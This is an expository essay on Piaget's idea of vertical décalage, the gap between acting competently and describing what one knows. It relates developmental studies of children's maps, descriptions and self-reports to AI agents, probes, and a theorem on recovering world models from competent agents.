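# Vertical décalage in AI agents: acting well in an environment and being able to describe it

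## The question and the terms it needs

A two-year-old can walk from her bedroom to the kitchen without getting lost, but it will be several years before she can draw a plan of her home. The Swiss developmental psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) called this sort of delay a vertical décalage, from the French word for a gap or shift. A similar question arises about AI agents, which are programs that act in an environment in pursuit of a goal. Some agents find their way through buildings, games or computer systems very reliably. Does that mean they could describe those places if asked? And if an agent does give a description, can people use it to check what the agent knows and what it will be able to do? These questions matter because asking an agent is easy, while nobody can watch it in every situation it might meet.

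### Two kinds of delay

Vertical décalage is the delay between mastering something in action and mastering it in thought, words or drawings. Ginsburg and Opper (2016), in *The Years 2 through 11*, a textbook chapter on Piaget's early work, explain the word "vertical" by the rising scale of ages. In their account, a child has to restructure at eleven, in verbal thought, what she learned at seven in action. Piaget (1955), in *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, wrote that children cannot at first put into words and concepts what they already know how to do, and he thought they had to repeat the work of coordination to catch up.

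A shortage of vocabulary does not fully explain the delay. Piaget showed children a model landscape about a metre square with three mountains, put a doll at one position after another, and asked what the doll could see. The children could answer without words by pointing, picking out one of several pictures, or laying out boxes the way the mountains would appear in a photograph taken from the doll's place. Children between four and six, who had been walking around solid objects for years, still picked the picture that showed their own view.

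It is harder to say whether this is a delay in mastering *the same thing*. A person can walk round a mountain without having to work out, from one spot, how it looks from the far side. Comparisons of doing with describing, in children or in machines, nearly always have this problem because the describing task requires something extra.

Horizontal décalage is the delay between solving one task and solving another of the same logical form at the same level of thought. In the usual example, an experimenter shows a child two balls of clay, has her agree that they contain the same amount, and rolls one into a sausage. According to Ginsburg and Opper (1988), in the companion chapter of *The Years 2 through 11* on Piaget's later work, children realise at about six or seven that the amount of clay has not changed. They don't realise that the ball and the sausage would still balance on a pair of scales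 until nine or ten, or that the two would displace the same volume of water until eleven or twelve. Piaget put a firm grasp of weight at eleven or twelve, so the exact ages are not reliable. The order is interesting because the children who succeed give the same arguments each time, sometimes in the same words, such as that nobody has added any clay or taken any away.

In the clay tasks, the delay is between one subject matter and another, not between doing and saying. The distinction between horizontal and vertical gaps also applies to AI agents. An agent shows a horizontal gap if it can cross one maze but gets lost in another with the same layout and different wallpaper. It shows a vertical gap if it crosses a maze every time but cannot sketch that same maze. Testing whether an agent can walk through a small flat and draw an office block measures a mixture of the two gaps.

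Piaget's term "décalage" implies a delay, since children who can walk a route eventually learn to draw a map of it. An AI agent that acts well in an environment will not necessarily learn to describe it. Until someone shows that this ability arrives later, there is evidence only of a gap between acting and describing, not of a delay.

### Agents and policies

An AI agent observes its environment, chooses an action, observes what has changed, and chooses again. The environment may be a real building, a video game or a company's file system. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. If *h* is everything the agent has observed so far and *a* is its next action, a policy is a function π with *a* = π(*h*). Many policies instead give a probability for each possible action. A programmer can write a policy by hand, but more often a training procedure finds one by repeatedly adjusting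 the numbers in a neural network until the resulting actions score well.

Competence here means reliable success at tasks in the environment, measured only by behaviour. The definition of a policy does not specify how π works internally. π could be a table with one line for each situation, or a detailed simulation of the environment that the agent runs before each move to predict where the move would lead.

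A program that has learned to play a video game or steer a robot outputs only button presses or motor commands, so it cannot describe anything. To get a description, a researcher must either add a component that turns the program's internal numbers into sentences or drawings, or examine the numbers herself.

A language model agent is in a different position, because its actions are text. A language model is a neural network that has learned, mostly from human writing, to predict how a text continues. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how engineers turn one into an agent. They surround the model with an ordinary program, which assembles a text containing the user's goal, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model continues this text with some reasoning and a request for an action, such as a search, a command or a move east. The program reads the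 request, carries it out if its rules permit, adds the result to the text as a new observation, and passes the whole text back to the model. This repeats until a stopping condition is met.

Such an agent can answer questions about its surroundings through the same channel it uses to act. Its training text usually includes many descriptions of kitchens, mazes and file systems, so it has processed these descriptions before it first acts in any such place, whereas the child walks around its surroundings before describing them.

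Such an agent also combines a model with a surrounding program. The program largely handles memory, permissions, retries and stopping rules, and small changes to the format of the text passed between program and model can change what the agent does. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a model may look less capable than it is because somebody has connected it badly to its tools. This complicates any comparison of what the agent does with what it says, because the model and the program together produce its behaviour, while the model produces its descriptions from whatever text the program supplies.

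### Behaviour, internal model and report

Behaviour is what an agent does in its environment. An internal model is information inside the agent about how the environment is laid out or how it responds to actions, whether or not the agent can state that information. A report is what the agent says, writes or draws when asked about the environment, its knowledge or its own workings. In everyday speech, what somebody "knows" can mean any of the three. This does little harm with adults, whose behaviour, internal models and reports usually agree, but in infants and machines they often don't.

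Psychologists who study infants have little evidence besides behaviour. Ginsburg and Opper describe a game in which Piaget hid a pencil in his hand and passed the hand under a beret, then a handkerchief, then a jacket, where he left the pencil. His young daughter Jacqueline ignored the hand and reached straight under the jacket. Piaget concluded that she had a mental stand-in for the pencil and had followed its movements while it was out of sight. His conclusion is reasonable, but a habit of looking under the last thing the hand went under would produce the same reach, and Piaget could not look inside Jacqueline's mind to see which explanation was right.

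An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers from the list before it. These numbers are the network's activations for that input. A researcher with access to the network can record all of them, but they come without labels. If the two-thousandth number in a list has to do with kitchens, nothing in the recording indicates that.

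A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to predict a given fact, such as which room the agent is in, from the activations. The researcher lets the agent wander and, at several thousand moments, records the activations, *x*, and the true room. For each room *r* she fits a list of weights *w*ᵣ and a constant *b*ᵣ, so that the score *w*ᵣ·*x* + *b*ᵣ is highest for the room the agent is in. She then tests the probe on moments she left out of the fitting. If it picks the right room far more often than chance, the activations carry information about the agent's location.

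The network may encode this information without the policy using it to choose the next move. To rule this out, the researcher has to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A large probe could also compute the answer itself from simpler information, such as the colour of the nearest wall, which is one reason to keep probes small.

People constantly argue from one of these three things to another. Four such inferences carry most of the weight where AI agents are concerned:

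- From behaviour to internal model: the agent gets around, so it must have something like a map inside it.
- From internal model to report: the map is in there, so the agent can produce it on request.
- From report to internal model: the agent has described the place correctly, so it has a map of the place. (Or, about its own workings: it has explained how it decides, so that is how it decides.)
- From report to behaviour: the agent has described the place correctly, so it will find its way around.

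There are reasons to be cautious about each of them, although all are tempting. The pencil game showed how a habit can be mistaken for a map.

Another observation of Jacqueline bears on the step from an internal model to a report. At sixteen months she watched a visiting boy scream, stamp and shove his playpen about, and the next day she did the same in her own. Ginsburg and Opper argue that she must have kept some representation of the scene overnight, since there was no longer anything in front of her to copy, and that her language was much too crude to have stored it. Piaget similarly came to distrust his own early interviews because they relied heavily on talk, and a child might understand more than she could put into words. Ginsburg and Opper write that in his later work he set real objects in front of children and, where he could, let them answer by handling the objects. So the lack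 of a report is weak evidence that the internal model is missing.

When people question a language model agent, they rely on inferences from what it reports. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* cautions that the reasoning such a model writes out may be a plausible story constructed after the fact, with little connection to the computation that produced the answer. It also argues that agents that learn from records of other people's activity can speak fluently about what to do but have a poor sense of what will work when they themselves act, with particular equipment in a particular place.

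The main views differ over which of these inferences hold. If describing is a separate achievement that comes after acting, as Piaget thought, an agent may have an internal model and be unable to report it. Some theorists hold that sufficiently general competence already contains a model of the environment, which would make it safe to infer a model from behaviour. Others reply that an agent can behave competently without such a model. If language models reverse the child's order, so that they can describe what to do before they can do it, or without ever being able to, then the inference from report to behaviour requires caution.

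### A flat with four rooms

A toy example shows how far apart the three things can drift. Four rooms form a square, with a door between each room and its neighbours on either side:

| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| **North** | Hall | Kitchen |
| **South** | Bedroom | Bathroom |

Two agents start in the hall, and each has to reach the bathroom. The rule follower has a two-line policy: in the hall, go east; in the kitchen, go south. The map user has a list of the four doors and a procedure that searches the list for a shortest route. Two routes are equally short, so suppose it chooses the one through the kitchen. Both agents then always reach the bathroom by the same path, so an observer would see no difference between them.

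Then somebody locks the door between the hall and the kitchen. The rule follower goes east, bumps into the door, is still in the hall, and so goes east again, repeating this forever. The map user bumps into the door once, removes it from its list of doors, searches the remaining three for a route, and goes south to the bedroom and then east to the bathroom.

The detour distinguishes the two agents, but passing it doesn't prove that an agent has a map. A programmer could make the rule follower pass by adding two lines: in the hall with the east door locked, go south; in the bedroom, go east. This gets harder as the tests multiply. If the agent can start in any room, the goal can be any other room, and each of the four doors can be open or locked, there are 12 × 16 = 192 situations, and a policy without a map might need a line for each. The map user covers them all with four facts and a search.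 A map is therefore a better explanation when an agent passes a wider range of tests, though a long enough table of rules would pass them too.

None of this shows whether either agent could describe the flat. The map user has a complete and correct list of doors in memory, but it can only output moves north, south, east and west, and no part of the program prints the list. The rule follower could be better at describing the flat. Suppose a programmer adds a full floor plan and a routine that answers questions from it, but leaves the original two-line policy unchanged. The rule follower will now answer every question about the flat correctly, including questions about the bedroom, but it will still walk into the locked door because its policy doesn't use the plan. An examiner who only asked questions would therefore give it full marks, while the map user would get none.

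## The view that describing is built separately, after acting

The map user in the four-room flat had a correct list of doors but no way to print it, which a programmer could fix in a few minutes. Piaget thought that a child who can find her way around has far more work to do before she can describe the place. In his view, she has to build her knowledge a second time, in thought, because what she knows in action is not yet in a form that can be expressed.

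### Piaget's two reasons for the delay

By the end of her second year, a child can picture an object moving where she can't see it, and can work out some solutions before she acts. Piaget believed these abilities don't pass straight into language, because action and conceptual thought have different aims. A baby who handles a new object wants a result. He suggested that if she could put her discoveries into words, she would say something like "one can do this with this object". Conceptual thought aims at true statements, and Piaget held that the search for truth depends on other people, who can check what somebody says.

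The English translation of Piaget's book renders décalage as "temporal displacement". A displacement "in comprehension" is the vertical kind, and one "in extension" is closer to the horizontal kind. The two can combine. Until about seven, the children Piaget questioned believed that the moon followed them. At four or five, his own children thought that mountains moved and changed shape as the family drove past, although they had stopped making this mistake about nearby objects years earlier.

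Piaget's main evidence on space was the task with the doll and the three model mountains, in which the youngest children chose their own view when asked for the doll's. Some children who had begun to improve mixed the doll's view with their own. Others got one relation right, such as left and right, but ignored what was in front of what. Piaget saw this progression as a repeat, several years later, of the sequence babies go through when they learn how objects move.

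He gave two reasons for the repetition. One is that acting requires only one viewpoint at a time. A two-year-old can turn a box over, look inside it and then imagine its far side. To represent the box as a whole, she has to combine these views into one system, so that she can move from any view to any other without touching the box, and handling boxes doesn't require her to build that system.

The other reason is that a child has a different motive for representing space than for acting in it. Piaget argued that although she could simply act in space, she tries to represent it to tell somebody something or to find something out from them. Other people stand in different places, so she faces the problem of several viewpoints as soon as she tries to do either.

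The argument about viewpoints is stronger because it predicts which tasks children will fail. The argument about motive is doubtful, because a traveller who lives alone still benefits from a map when she finds a road closed, and the map user in the flat consulted its list of doors only for its own benefit. It is also unclear whether either argument applies to a language model, which learns from text that many people wrote to tell each other things.

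### The walk to school

The popular illustration of vertical décalage, the two-year-old who cannot yet draw a plan of her home, seems to come from later summaries of Piaget. His own closest example is in *The Psychology of the Child* (1969), where he and his collaborator Bärbel Inhelder described children of four and five who walked to school and back by themselves every day. The children couldn't lay out the route when the researchers gave them small cardboard houses, streets and a river.

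*The Child's Conception of Geometry* (1960), by Piaget, Inhelder and Alina Szeminska, reports the experiments behind this example. The researchers asked children in Geneva to build a model of their school and its surroundings in a tray of sand, to draw a plan, and to describe the way to a place they knew. They also turned the model school 180 degrees and asked whether anything else now had to move.

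The youngest children described a series of movements, such as going straight on and then turning. They mentioned landmarks, but added them afterwards, wherever the remembered movements seemed to require them. From about seven, children could correctly arrange the buildings around one spot and then around another, but could not join the two clusters. They could not put everything into a single layout, or move the rest of the model correctly when the school was turned round, until around nine.

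Later psychologists described this as a shift from route knowledge, which is knowing which way to turn at each place, to survey knowledge, which is knowing the overall layout as on a map. If a child walks to school using route knowledge alone, she can't build a good model of the neighbourhood because she doesn't know its layout, which she never needed for the walk. The delay between walking the route and describing it would then be partly a delay in learning the layout. To find out whether she knows the layout, a researcher would need to test whether she can find a detour when her usual street is blocked, as with the locked door in the flat.

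### Children who cannot say how they did it

Piaget avoided this difficulty in later experiments by asking children to describe what they themselves had just done. *The Grasp of Consciousness* (Piaget, 1976) reports the results for children from age four to adolescence, who crawled, flicked tiddlywinks and built ramps for toy cars, and then explained how they had done it.

Ducret (2000), in *Jean Piaget 1968-1979*, summarises the experiments, including one on crawling. The experimenter asked a child to walk on all fours and then say how she had done it. Next the child had to tell the experimenter, or a doll, how to crawl. Finally she had to crawl the way she had described. Children between four and six gave descriptions that had little to do with how they moved, while children between seven and ten described their movements correctly. Some five- and six-year-olds who described their crawling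 wrongly then changed how they crawled to match the description.

Ducret adds that adults also have some trouble with this question. Readers can test themselves by trying to say which hand moves with which knee when crawling, before getting down on the floor.

The sling task shows the errors in more detail. A child swung a ball on a string in a circle along the floor and tried to release it so that it would land in a box. Suppose the circle is a clock face, with the child at six o'clock and the box beyond twelve. A ball going clockwise has to be released at about nine, when it is heading towards the far side of the circle, because it keeps moving in the same direction after release. A ball going anticlockwise has to be released at about three.

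Children of four and five managed to hit the box by trial and error. When asked where they had let go of the ball, they placed the release at six o'clock, where they were. Children of seven and eight placed it at twelve o'clock, directly in front of the box. At around nine, children made the same sort of mistake at first and then corrected themselves, but they still drew the ball's path with a bend in it. Children didn't give the right answer straight away until eleven or twelve, about seven years after they could hit the box.

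Some of the seven- and eight-year-olds also said correctly that a released ball flies off along the tangent, the straight line that just touches the circle at the point of release. But they didn't connect this with what they said about hitting the box. They could hit the box and state the relevant general principle, but still described what they had done incorrectly.

Children could even misreport what was in front of them. In another task they learned to press on the back of a ping-pong ball so that it shot forwards and then rolled back. The ball spins backwards from the start, but seven-year-olds insisted they saw it spinning forwards. Some of them corrected themselves when the experimenter used a ball that was half black and half white, but they went back to the wrong answer when given a plain white ball again.

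In *Les raisons fonctionnelles de la prise de conscience*, a short text from 1972, Piaget explained these results by the order in which people become aware of the parts of an action. A child first knows her goal and whether she reached it, which are the outer edges of the action, where it meets the object. What she did in between can remain unconscious, and she becomes aware of it by working inwards from the edges. The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède had suggested that people become aware of what they are doing when it stops working. Piaget agreed that failure is one cause, since it makes a child look for the step that went wrong. But children also come to describe actions they don't fail at, such as crawling. He thought that in such cases they begin to compare situations and ask why one method works better than another.

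Ginsburg and Opper object that Piaget relied too heavily on talk as evidence of awareness. They discuss a six-year-old boy who arranged a set of cards by size with only one mistake, which he easily corrected. He described his plan as putting down "the big one, another big one, another big one", followed by several that he called "the smaller middle-size one". An ordering is hard to describe in words, so he may have understood his method better than he could express it.

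This is a fair criticism of the card task, but a weaker one of the sling task. The boy with the cards gave a vague answer, whereas the seven-year-olds with the sling gave definite, wrong ones. A child who can say "there" and point at twelve o'clock needs no more vocabulary to point at nine. It is harder to tell how common each kind of answer was. Ducret notes that the ping-pong chapter has a table of answers by age, the only one he knows of in Piaget's late work.

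### Karmiloff-Smith's levels

Annette Karmiloff-Smith (1938–2016), a developmental psychologist who had worked with Piaget in Geneva, tried to specify what gets rebuilt. In *Beyond Modularity* (1992) she proposed that children, after learning to do something, go on to recode what they have learned in new formats, each of which is more widely usable than the last. She called this representational redescription and distinguished four levels:

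- Implicit (I): the knowledge is a procedure that runs from start to finish. A beginner at the piano can play a tune through but cannot start in the middle.
- Explicit 1 (E1): the child has recoded the procedure in a simpler form, with separate parts that she can rearrange and relate to other knowledge. She is not aware of it and cannot state it.
- Explicit 2 (E2): she is aware of the knowledge but cannot put it into words, although she might manage a diagram.
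- Explicit 3 (E3): she can state it in words.

Each recoding loses detail, and the original procedure remains available. On this account, a child moves from doing to saying in several steps rather than one, and in between has knowledge that they can use flexibly but not report. Karmiloff-Smith admitted that researchers had hardly studied E2 separately from E3.

Her best-known evidence came from an earlier study with Inhelder, *If You Want to Get Ahead, Get a Theory* (1975). They asked children aged four to nine to balance blocks on a narrow metal bar. Some blocks were symmetrical and balanced at the middle. Others were weighted at one end, some with hidden lead, and balanced well away from the middle. The children first stood one cylinder on top of another to show that their hands were steady enough.

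Four- and five-year-olds balanced the blocks well by pushing each one back and forth until they felt it settle. Six- and seven-year-olds did worse. They placed the exact middle of every block on the bar, and when a weighted one fell off, they put it back in the same place, more carefully. Eventually they set such blocks aside as impossible to balance. Eight-year-olds succeeded by estimating where the weight was.

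Karmiloff-Smith argued that the middle group had formed a theory that things balance at their middles, and that this theory was an early recoding of what they had learned by feel. Most of them could not state it. They could balance the weighted blocks with their eyes closed, so they still had the younger children's method.

Her interpretation explains why performance dips, which gradual improvement alone does not. It also resembles the crawling result, in which children changed a crawl that worked well to match an inaccurate description of it. Rebuilding knowledge in a new form can therefore interfere with the old form for a while. But she inferred the E1 level from behaviour, and the children would have behaved the same way if they had learned a rule of thumb from playing with blocks at home and never recoded anything.

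### How long the delay lasts

Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998), in *Conscious and Unconscious Strategy Discoveries*, found a way to observe the delay as it happened. They gave German second-graders sums such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add the five and take it away again, or notice that the fives cancel and answer 18 at once. Adding and subtracting typically took the children eight seconds or more, and the shortcut took four or less. After each sum, the researchers asked how the child had got the answer, so they could compare the child's explanation with the time taken.

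Almost nine in ten children went through a period when they answered too quickly to have done the arithmetic but said they had done it. About 80 per cent of these children were describing the shortcut within five sums of first using it without saying so.

The children acted before they could describe what they did, as Piaget predicted, but the delay was a few minutes, compared with seven years for the sling. A child who says "the fives cancel" is describing symbols she is already looking at and needs no new ideas, whereas to explain the sling she has to understand the direction of a moving ball. Much of the longer delay probably comes from learning the ideas that a correct description requires, which is what Piaget meant by reconstruction. The brief delay in arithmetic is better evidence that acting comes before reporting even when those ideas are in place. This interpretation assumes that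 a four-second answer means the child used a shortcut, and that the children weren't just giving the explanation they thought a teacher would want.

### Adults at a sugar factory

The same separation appears in adults. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to run a simulated sugar factory. On each turn a participant chose the size of the workforce and tried to keep output at 9,000 tons. If *W* is the workforce in hundreds, and *P* is output in thousands of tons, the program calculated

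*P*(new) = 2*W* − *P*(old) + *e*

where *e* was −1, 0 or +1 at random. The participants didn't know the formula.

The minus sign makes the factory awkward to run. Without the random term, if output is 6 and the manager keeps the workforce at 9, the next output is 18 − 6 = 12, the one after is 18 − 12 = 6, and output keeps alternating between the two. To reach an output of 9, she must choose a workforce halfway between the current output *P* and the target, (9 + *P*)/2, which is 7.5 when output is 6. The program accepts only whole numbers, so she has to pick 7 or 8, which brings output to 8 or 10.

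With practice, people got better at controlling output but no better at answering written questions about how the factory behaved. When Berry and Broadbent explained the principles to another group, that group answered the questions better but ran the factory no better. The explanation improved both only when participants also had to give a reason aloud for each choice as they worked. Participants who controlled the factory best tended to score slightly worse on the questions.

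These results suggest that the two kinds of knowledge are separate even in people with a full command of language. Later work offered a less dramatic explanation. In *Role of Specific Instances in Controlling a Dynamic System*, Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey (1995) found that people did best in situations where they had already made a correct choice, as if they were looking up old cases. People who worked this way would have had no rule to state.

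Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, pointed out that participants who manage the factory well spend nearly all their time close to the target. They see little of how the factory behaves away from it, but the written questions covered a wider range of its behaviour. Part of the gap between acting and describing was therefore horizontal, a difference between familiar and unfamiliar situations, and would have appeared even if participants had answered by acting instead of writing.

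### Were the descriptive tasks too hard?

Similar objections apply to the work on children and maps. To draw a layout, a child must control a pencil, choose a scale and represent solid things on flat paper, and may fail at any of these while knowing the layout well. Piaget was aware of this. In its account of his drawing studies, the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science (2017) notes that, on his theory, drawing soon falls behind the child's mental conception of space, especially for complicated three-dimensional constructions.

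In at least one experiment he checked whether poor drawing skill could explain the children's errors. Ginsburg and Opper describe how he showed children ten sticks in order of length and a week later asked them to draw the row from memory. Some drew a group of identical long sticks beside a group of identical short ones. The same children drew the row far more accurately when they could look at it, so a lack of drawing skill did not explain their errors. This check is harder to run for a drawing of a whole neighbourhood, because the child can't see all of it at once to copy it.

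Researchers who made the tasks easier found mapping ability at much younger ages. In *Mapping at the Age of Three*, the geographers James Blaut and David Stea (1974) gave small children toy houses, cars and strips of road. Three-year-olds arranged them into a recognisable landscape, which Blaut and Stea counted as map-making because it represents a place in miniature as it looks from above. Thommen and her colleagues (2010), who asked children to draw their journey from home to school, cite some researchers who date real mastery of maps to after age ten and others who report abilities well before that.

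Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a map. Arranging toys into a town is easier than reproducing a particular town with the distances right. Lynn Liben and Roger Downs (1989), in *Understanding Maps as Symbols*, found that preschool children who could recognise a map as a picture of a place often misread its parts. Some thought a road shown in red must really be red, and some denied that a line could be a road because two cars wouldn't fit on it.

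Critics made similar changes to Piaget's three mountains task. Martin Hughes (1975), in his Edinburgh thesis *Egocentrism in Preschool Children*, set up two crossing walls and asked children to hide a boy doll where neither of two policeman dolls could see him. Children between three and a half and five answered correctly about 90 per cent of the time. But a child can solve this task by checking whether a wall is in the way, without working out how anything looks to the policemen, so Hughes's result contradicts Piaget's less directly than it first appears to.

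Helene Borke's *Piaget's Mountains Revisited* (1975) kept closer to the original question. Grover from *Sesame Street* drove around a model landscape, and the child turned a copy until it showed what Grover saw. Three-year-olds were right about 80 per cent of the time with a farm and other familiar scenes, but only about 42 per cent of the time with a version of Piaget's mountains. Young children can therefore work out another person's view if they can easily tell the objects apart and can answer by turning a model. Piaget's first reason still explains why the problem is hard, but the ages he gave are too late.

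### Using a model and lacking a map

Judy DeLoache (1987), in *Rapid Change in the Symbolic Functioning of Very Young Children*, studied an even more basic ability. She hid a small toy dog in a scale model of a room while a child watched, and told the child that a big dog was hiding in the same place in the real room next door. Three-year-olds went straight to the right spot in about three-quarters of trials, while children six or seven months younger did so in about 15 per cent. Both groups could still find the small toy in the model, so the younger children had not forgotten where it was.

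The children had trouble seeing that the model stood for the room. *The Credible Shrinking Room* (DeLoache, Kevin Miller and Karl Rosengren, 1997) tested this by persuading children of two and a half that a machine could shrink a room. These children believed that the model *was* the room, and most of their searches succeeded. They could match one layout to another as long as they didn't have to treat one as a symbol.

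This supports the idea that describing requires an ability that acting does not, since a map and a sentence are both symbols. But children gain that ability quite suddenly at about age three, so its absence cannot explain delays that last until age nine or eleven.

The behavior of one child gives reason to question what Piaget assumed about acting. For *Spatial Knowledge and Geometric Representation in a Child Blind from Birth* (1981), Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke walked a girl of two and a half from her mother's chair to each of three other places in a room and back. Then they asked her to go directly between places she had never walked between, and she set off in roughly the right direction more often than expected by chance.

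To find those new routes, she had to combine the distances and angles of the walks she had memorised from the chair, which is already some way towards survey knowledge. So at an age when children can describe very little of a layout, their actions may draw on more than a single viewpoint. *Early Map Use as an Unlearned Ability* (Landau, 1986) reports that the same girl, at four, could use a simple raised map to find her way, though nobody had taught her to read one. That is a much shorter delay than Piaget's, at least for reading maps. However, she was only one child, and reading a map is easier than making one.

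The psychologist David Uttal has also questioned the direction of influence. A person moving through a large space sees its parts one at a time, while a map shows them all together. Uttal argued in 2000 that using maps teaches children to think about the parts of a space together, so that describing changes what they know. He and Henry Wellman had found support for this in *Young Children's Representation of Spatial Information Acquired from Maps* (1989). Children between four and seven who had memorised a map of a playhouse before going in were better at predicting which room came next than children who had learned only what the rooms contained. The experiment shows that a map helps in the place it depicts, but not whether using maps makes a child better at thinking about space in general.

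### One memory, two tests

All the explanations so far suppose that a person who passes one test and fails another is missing an idea, a recoding or an understanding of symbols. In *Active versus Latent Representations*, J. Bruce Morton and Yuko Munakata (2002) built a neural network with no such gap. They modelled a card game in which children sort pictures first by colour and then by shape. Most three-year-olds learn the colour game easily but go on sorting by colour after the experimenter announces the shape game. Yet if she asks them where trucks go in the shape game, they point to the correct tray.

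This gap is the reverse of Piaget's, since the children give the right answer and then do the wrong thing. In the network, one group of units holds the current rule by staying active through connections that loop back to it. Practice at the colour game has strengthened the connections that sort by colour. Morton and Munakata represented a child's age by the strength of the looping connections.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a three-year-old's memory of the shape rule pulls towards the correct tray with a strength of 4, and the old colour habit pulls with a strength of 6. A question about "trucks" mentions no colour, so it doesn't trigger the habit, and a strength of 4 is enough for the child to answer correctly. A card with a red truck on it triggers both the memory and the habit, and the child sorts by colour because the habit is stronger. Once the memory has grown to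 7, the child passes both tests. The child uses the same memory for talking and acting throughout, and the only change is that it gets stronger.

In *All Together Now* (2001), Munakata and Benjamin Yerys tested the idea on children by making the question as hard as the sorting. When they asked where the *red* trucks go in the shape game, the difference between how well the children answered and how well they sorted largely disappeared.

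The same reasoning could also explain Piaget's direction. A child at a street corner needs to remember only enough of the layout to choose between left and right, and seeing the street helps her remember. To draw the neighbourhood on a blank sheet, she has to keep many such facts active at once without that help. A moderately strong memory would get her to school but still produce a poor map. The network did not simulate map drawing, so for routes this explanation is only a possibility.

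Habit might even explain the children's mistakes with the sling. People usually throw from directly in front of the target, and this habit, if strong, could push a seven-year-old towards twelve o'clock when she tries to remember where she let go. An experimenter could test this by removing the box and asking where the ball had left the circle. If the children then said nine o'clock, they knew all along, and the habit was distorting their answers. If they still got it wrong, Piaget's claim that they have to reconstruct the action would be much stronger.

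## The view that general competence already contains a model of the environment

In the four-room flat, a rule follower with enough added rules could pass the same tests as the map user. Some researchers argue that this doesn't matter once an agent succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks. They say such an agent must contain accurate information about how its environment responds to actions, whether it has a map or an enormous table of rules. An outsider can then extract that information without asking the agent to describe anything.

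The idea is older than modern AI. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who studied control systems, published a theorem titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but they proved less than that. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the theorem only shows, under strong assumptions, that the best regulator always gives the same response to the same state. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would therefore qualify as a "model". Richens and colleagues set out to prove something closer to what Conant and Ashby had claimed.

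Researchers use the phrase "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models. Richens and colleagues use the phrase more narrowly, to mean the probabilities that each action will lead from any one state of the environment to any other.

### What the theorem assumes

If an agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s*′ with some probability, written *P*ₛₛ′(*a*). In the flat, the states are the four rooms and the actions are moves north, south, east and west. Suppose the door from the hall to the kitchen now sticks, so that going east from the hall reaches the kitchen with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent in the hall. The theorem concerns how well somebody can recover these probabilities by watching the agent's choices.

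Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent has at least two actions and always sees which state it is in, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Few real places meet all these conditions. When people rearrange the furniture in a building, the transition probabilities can change, and a robot that can fall down a staircase but not climb it cannot get back to the top.

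The agent's policy is a function of both its observations and the goal it is given. Goals are built from simple conditions that must hold now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can require several conditions in order, and it can join alternatives with "or". The depth of a goal, *n*, is the number of conditions in its longest sequence, so "get to the kitchen, then the bathroom" has a depth of two.

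An agent counts as competent here if, for every goal up to depth *n*, it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, a competent agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned, except that it doesn't choose its actions at random.

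### Offering the agent pairs of goals

Suppose an examiner wants to find out how often the sticking door opens, but she can only set the agent goals and watch its first move. She gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. In ten tries, the door must open at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The goal requires a different first move for each alternative, so that move commits the agent to one of them. After that, the agent can only keep returning to the hall and trying the door, which it can't influence, so its success depends on having picked the likelier alternative.

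With a probability of 0.7 for each attempt, the chances are:

| *k* | Door opens at most *k* times | Door opens more than *k* times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

A perfect agent picks "more than *k*" until *k* reaches 7 and then switches to "at most *k*". The examiner raises *k* one step at a time, notes the switching point *k*\* = 7, divides it by the ten attempts, and gets 0.7.

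Richens and colleagues use two slightly different estimates. Their printed algorithm subtracts a half before dividing, which gives (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, and they use this version to work out how the error shrinks when the agent is nearly perfect and there are many attempts. Their general error bound is for the simpler estimate, 7/10. The simpler estimate is exactly right here by coincidence, because a perfect agent would switch at 7 for any door that opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.

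The examiner does not have to wait for the ten attempts, since she learns what she wants to know from the first move. She also never asks for a number, and the answer can be an action, as in Piaget's later interviews.

To recover the whole list, she has to repeat the procedure for every combination of starting state, action and resulting state. The flat has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. In a building with twenty light switches, each on or off, the switches alone give over a million states. The theorem establishes what can be recovered in principle, but this procedure is practical only in small environments.

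### How accurate the recovered model is

Write *p* for the true probability and *p̂* for the examiner's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where *n* is the greatest depth of goal at which the agent is competent and δ is its failure rate. Each attempt at the door adds two conditions to the goal, getting to the hall and trying the door, then seeing what happens. The committing first move adds one more. Ten attempts therefore need a depth of 21. For a perfect agent and *p* = 0.7, the bound is √(0.42/20), or about 0.14, and both estimates are well within it. With a hundred attempts it falls to about 0.05.

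An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option if its chance of success is at least half that of the better one. At *k* = 6 it may pick "at most 6", because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. At *k* = 7 it may pick "more than 7", because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. At *k* = 8 it has to pick "at most 8". The examiner could therefore find a switching point of 6, 7 or 8 and estimate anything from 0.6 to 0.8. More attempts reduce this error too. An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if its success rate on very long goals is at least a fixed fraction of the best possible.

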